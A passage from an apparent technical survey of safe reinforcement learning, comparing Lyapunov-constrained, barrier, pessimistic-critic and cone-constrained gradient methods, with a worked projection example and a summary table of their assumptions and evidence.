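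The experiments support this reading. On a simple system controlled by acceleration, with $\alpha=0.2$ and 20 seeds, learning with the exploratory policy identified 44% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm with ten seeds, the share of states wrongly labelled safe was 4.1% with the exploratory policy, 5.2% with the Lyapunov constraint alone and 7.3% for the baseline. Huh and Yang report that using the constraint alone worsened overall performance on the arm. They suggest running several seeds and keeping the best, because results with the exploratory policy varied widely. A designer can use the method to find safe starting states and a cautious first policy, but needs another algorithm to improve task performance because the method has no task reward.

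### A stalled budget: lowering cost and risk together

Safe policy iteration stops improving the policy once the constraint slack is used up, even if moving budget from one state to another would help. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) update the whole policy in a direction that both improves task performance and reduces risk.

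They aim for a policy that never enters an unsafe state. Their risk measure $F$ replaces the constraint value function. If $u(x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how unsafe a state is at the moment, then

$$F_\pi(x)=u(x)+\gamma\big(1-u(x)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[F_\pi(x')\big].$$

$F$ is zero only if the policy avoids every unsafe state from $x$ onwards with probability one, and there is no threshold or budget for violations.

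The agent computes one gradient that improves task performance and another that lowers the risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then adds the two remainders with weights that balance their sizes. Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, smooth objectives and a small enough step, this update raises the return and lowers the average risk from the start. The step size does not depend on how sharply the gradients conflict.

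This guarantee holds for every such update, but it differs from the Lyapunov guarantee. A Lyapunov update keeps a feasible policy below a threshold and may use up slack. A cone-constrained update can start from an unsafe policy and reduce its risk, but the new policy may still be far from acceptable. A second theorem shows that the policy gets close to the lowest possible risk in a finite number of updates if the risk gradient stays large whenever the risk is well above its minimum.

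The proof for a single update does not depend on what the risk measure represents, so the same projection can use expected constraint cost. With the two junction probabilities as the parameters, the task gradient is $(3,6)$ and the direction that lowers constraint cost is $(-1,-1)$. The combined direction is about $(-0.59,0.43)$, which lowers $p_1$ and raises $p_2$. The stalled policy has a probability of 0.25 at both junctions. If the agent follows the combined direction from there until $p_1$ reaches zero, $p_2$ rises to 0.43, the objective cost falls from 8.75 to 8.42, and the constraint cost falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Lyapunov updates could then use the new slack. Hao and colleagues did not test this combination, and sampled gradients would weaken the guarantee.

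The method was tested on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. Over the last tenth of training, its episode violation rates were 0.3% to 4.9%, compared with 4.8% to 50% for CPO. Its return was much higher than CPO's on one task, slightly higher on another and lower on the other two. CPO aims only to limit an average, which partly explains its higher violation rates. The figures also exclude policies from earlier in training, which matter most when an agent learns on real hardware. The experiments included no Lyapunov baseline. The theory assumes deterministic transitions, but in a noisy environment there may be no policy that is certain to avoid unsafe states.

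### The constructions by weakness

| Weakness | Construction | New assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused budget, and the work of building $L$ | Satija and colleagues: add the expected cost already incurred | Every policy can reach every state; very small steps for the safety proof | Better compliance than the Lyapunov method from random starts, with one failure on Point-Circle |
| Updates that cross the limit | Sikchi and colleagues: logarithmic barrier on the Lyapunov constraint | Positive slack and fresh data at each update | 1.6% unsafe policies against 42% for SDDPG-a on seven tasks |
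| No feasible start | Jeddi and colleagues: safe DQN with a violation predictor | The predictor is reliable before the policy is safe | Early compliance in grid worlds, with several changes tested together |
| Critics that underestimate danger | Bharadhwaj and colleagues: pessimistic critic that limits the probability of failure | The overestimate outweighs the error from each policy step | Up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, but no Lyapunov comparison |
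| Hazards that matter on first contact | Huh and Yang: Lyapunov function for the probability of reaching a hazard | Safety is the only objective | 44% of safe states identified against 34%, with wide variation on the robot arm |
| Budget stuck in the wrong state | Hao and colleagues: projected gradients, designed for states that the agent must never enter | Exact gradients and smooth objectives | Violation rates of 0.3% to 4.9% late in training; the transfer of budget is only a calculation |
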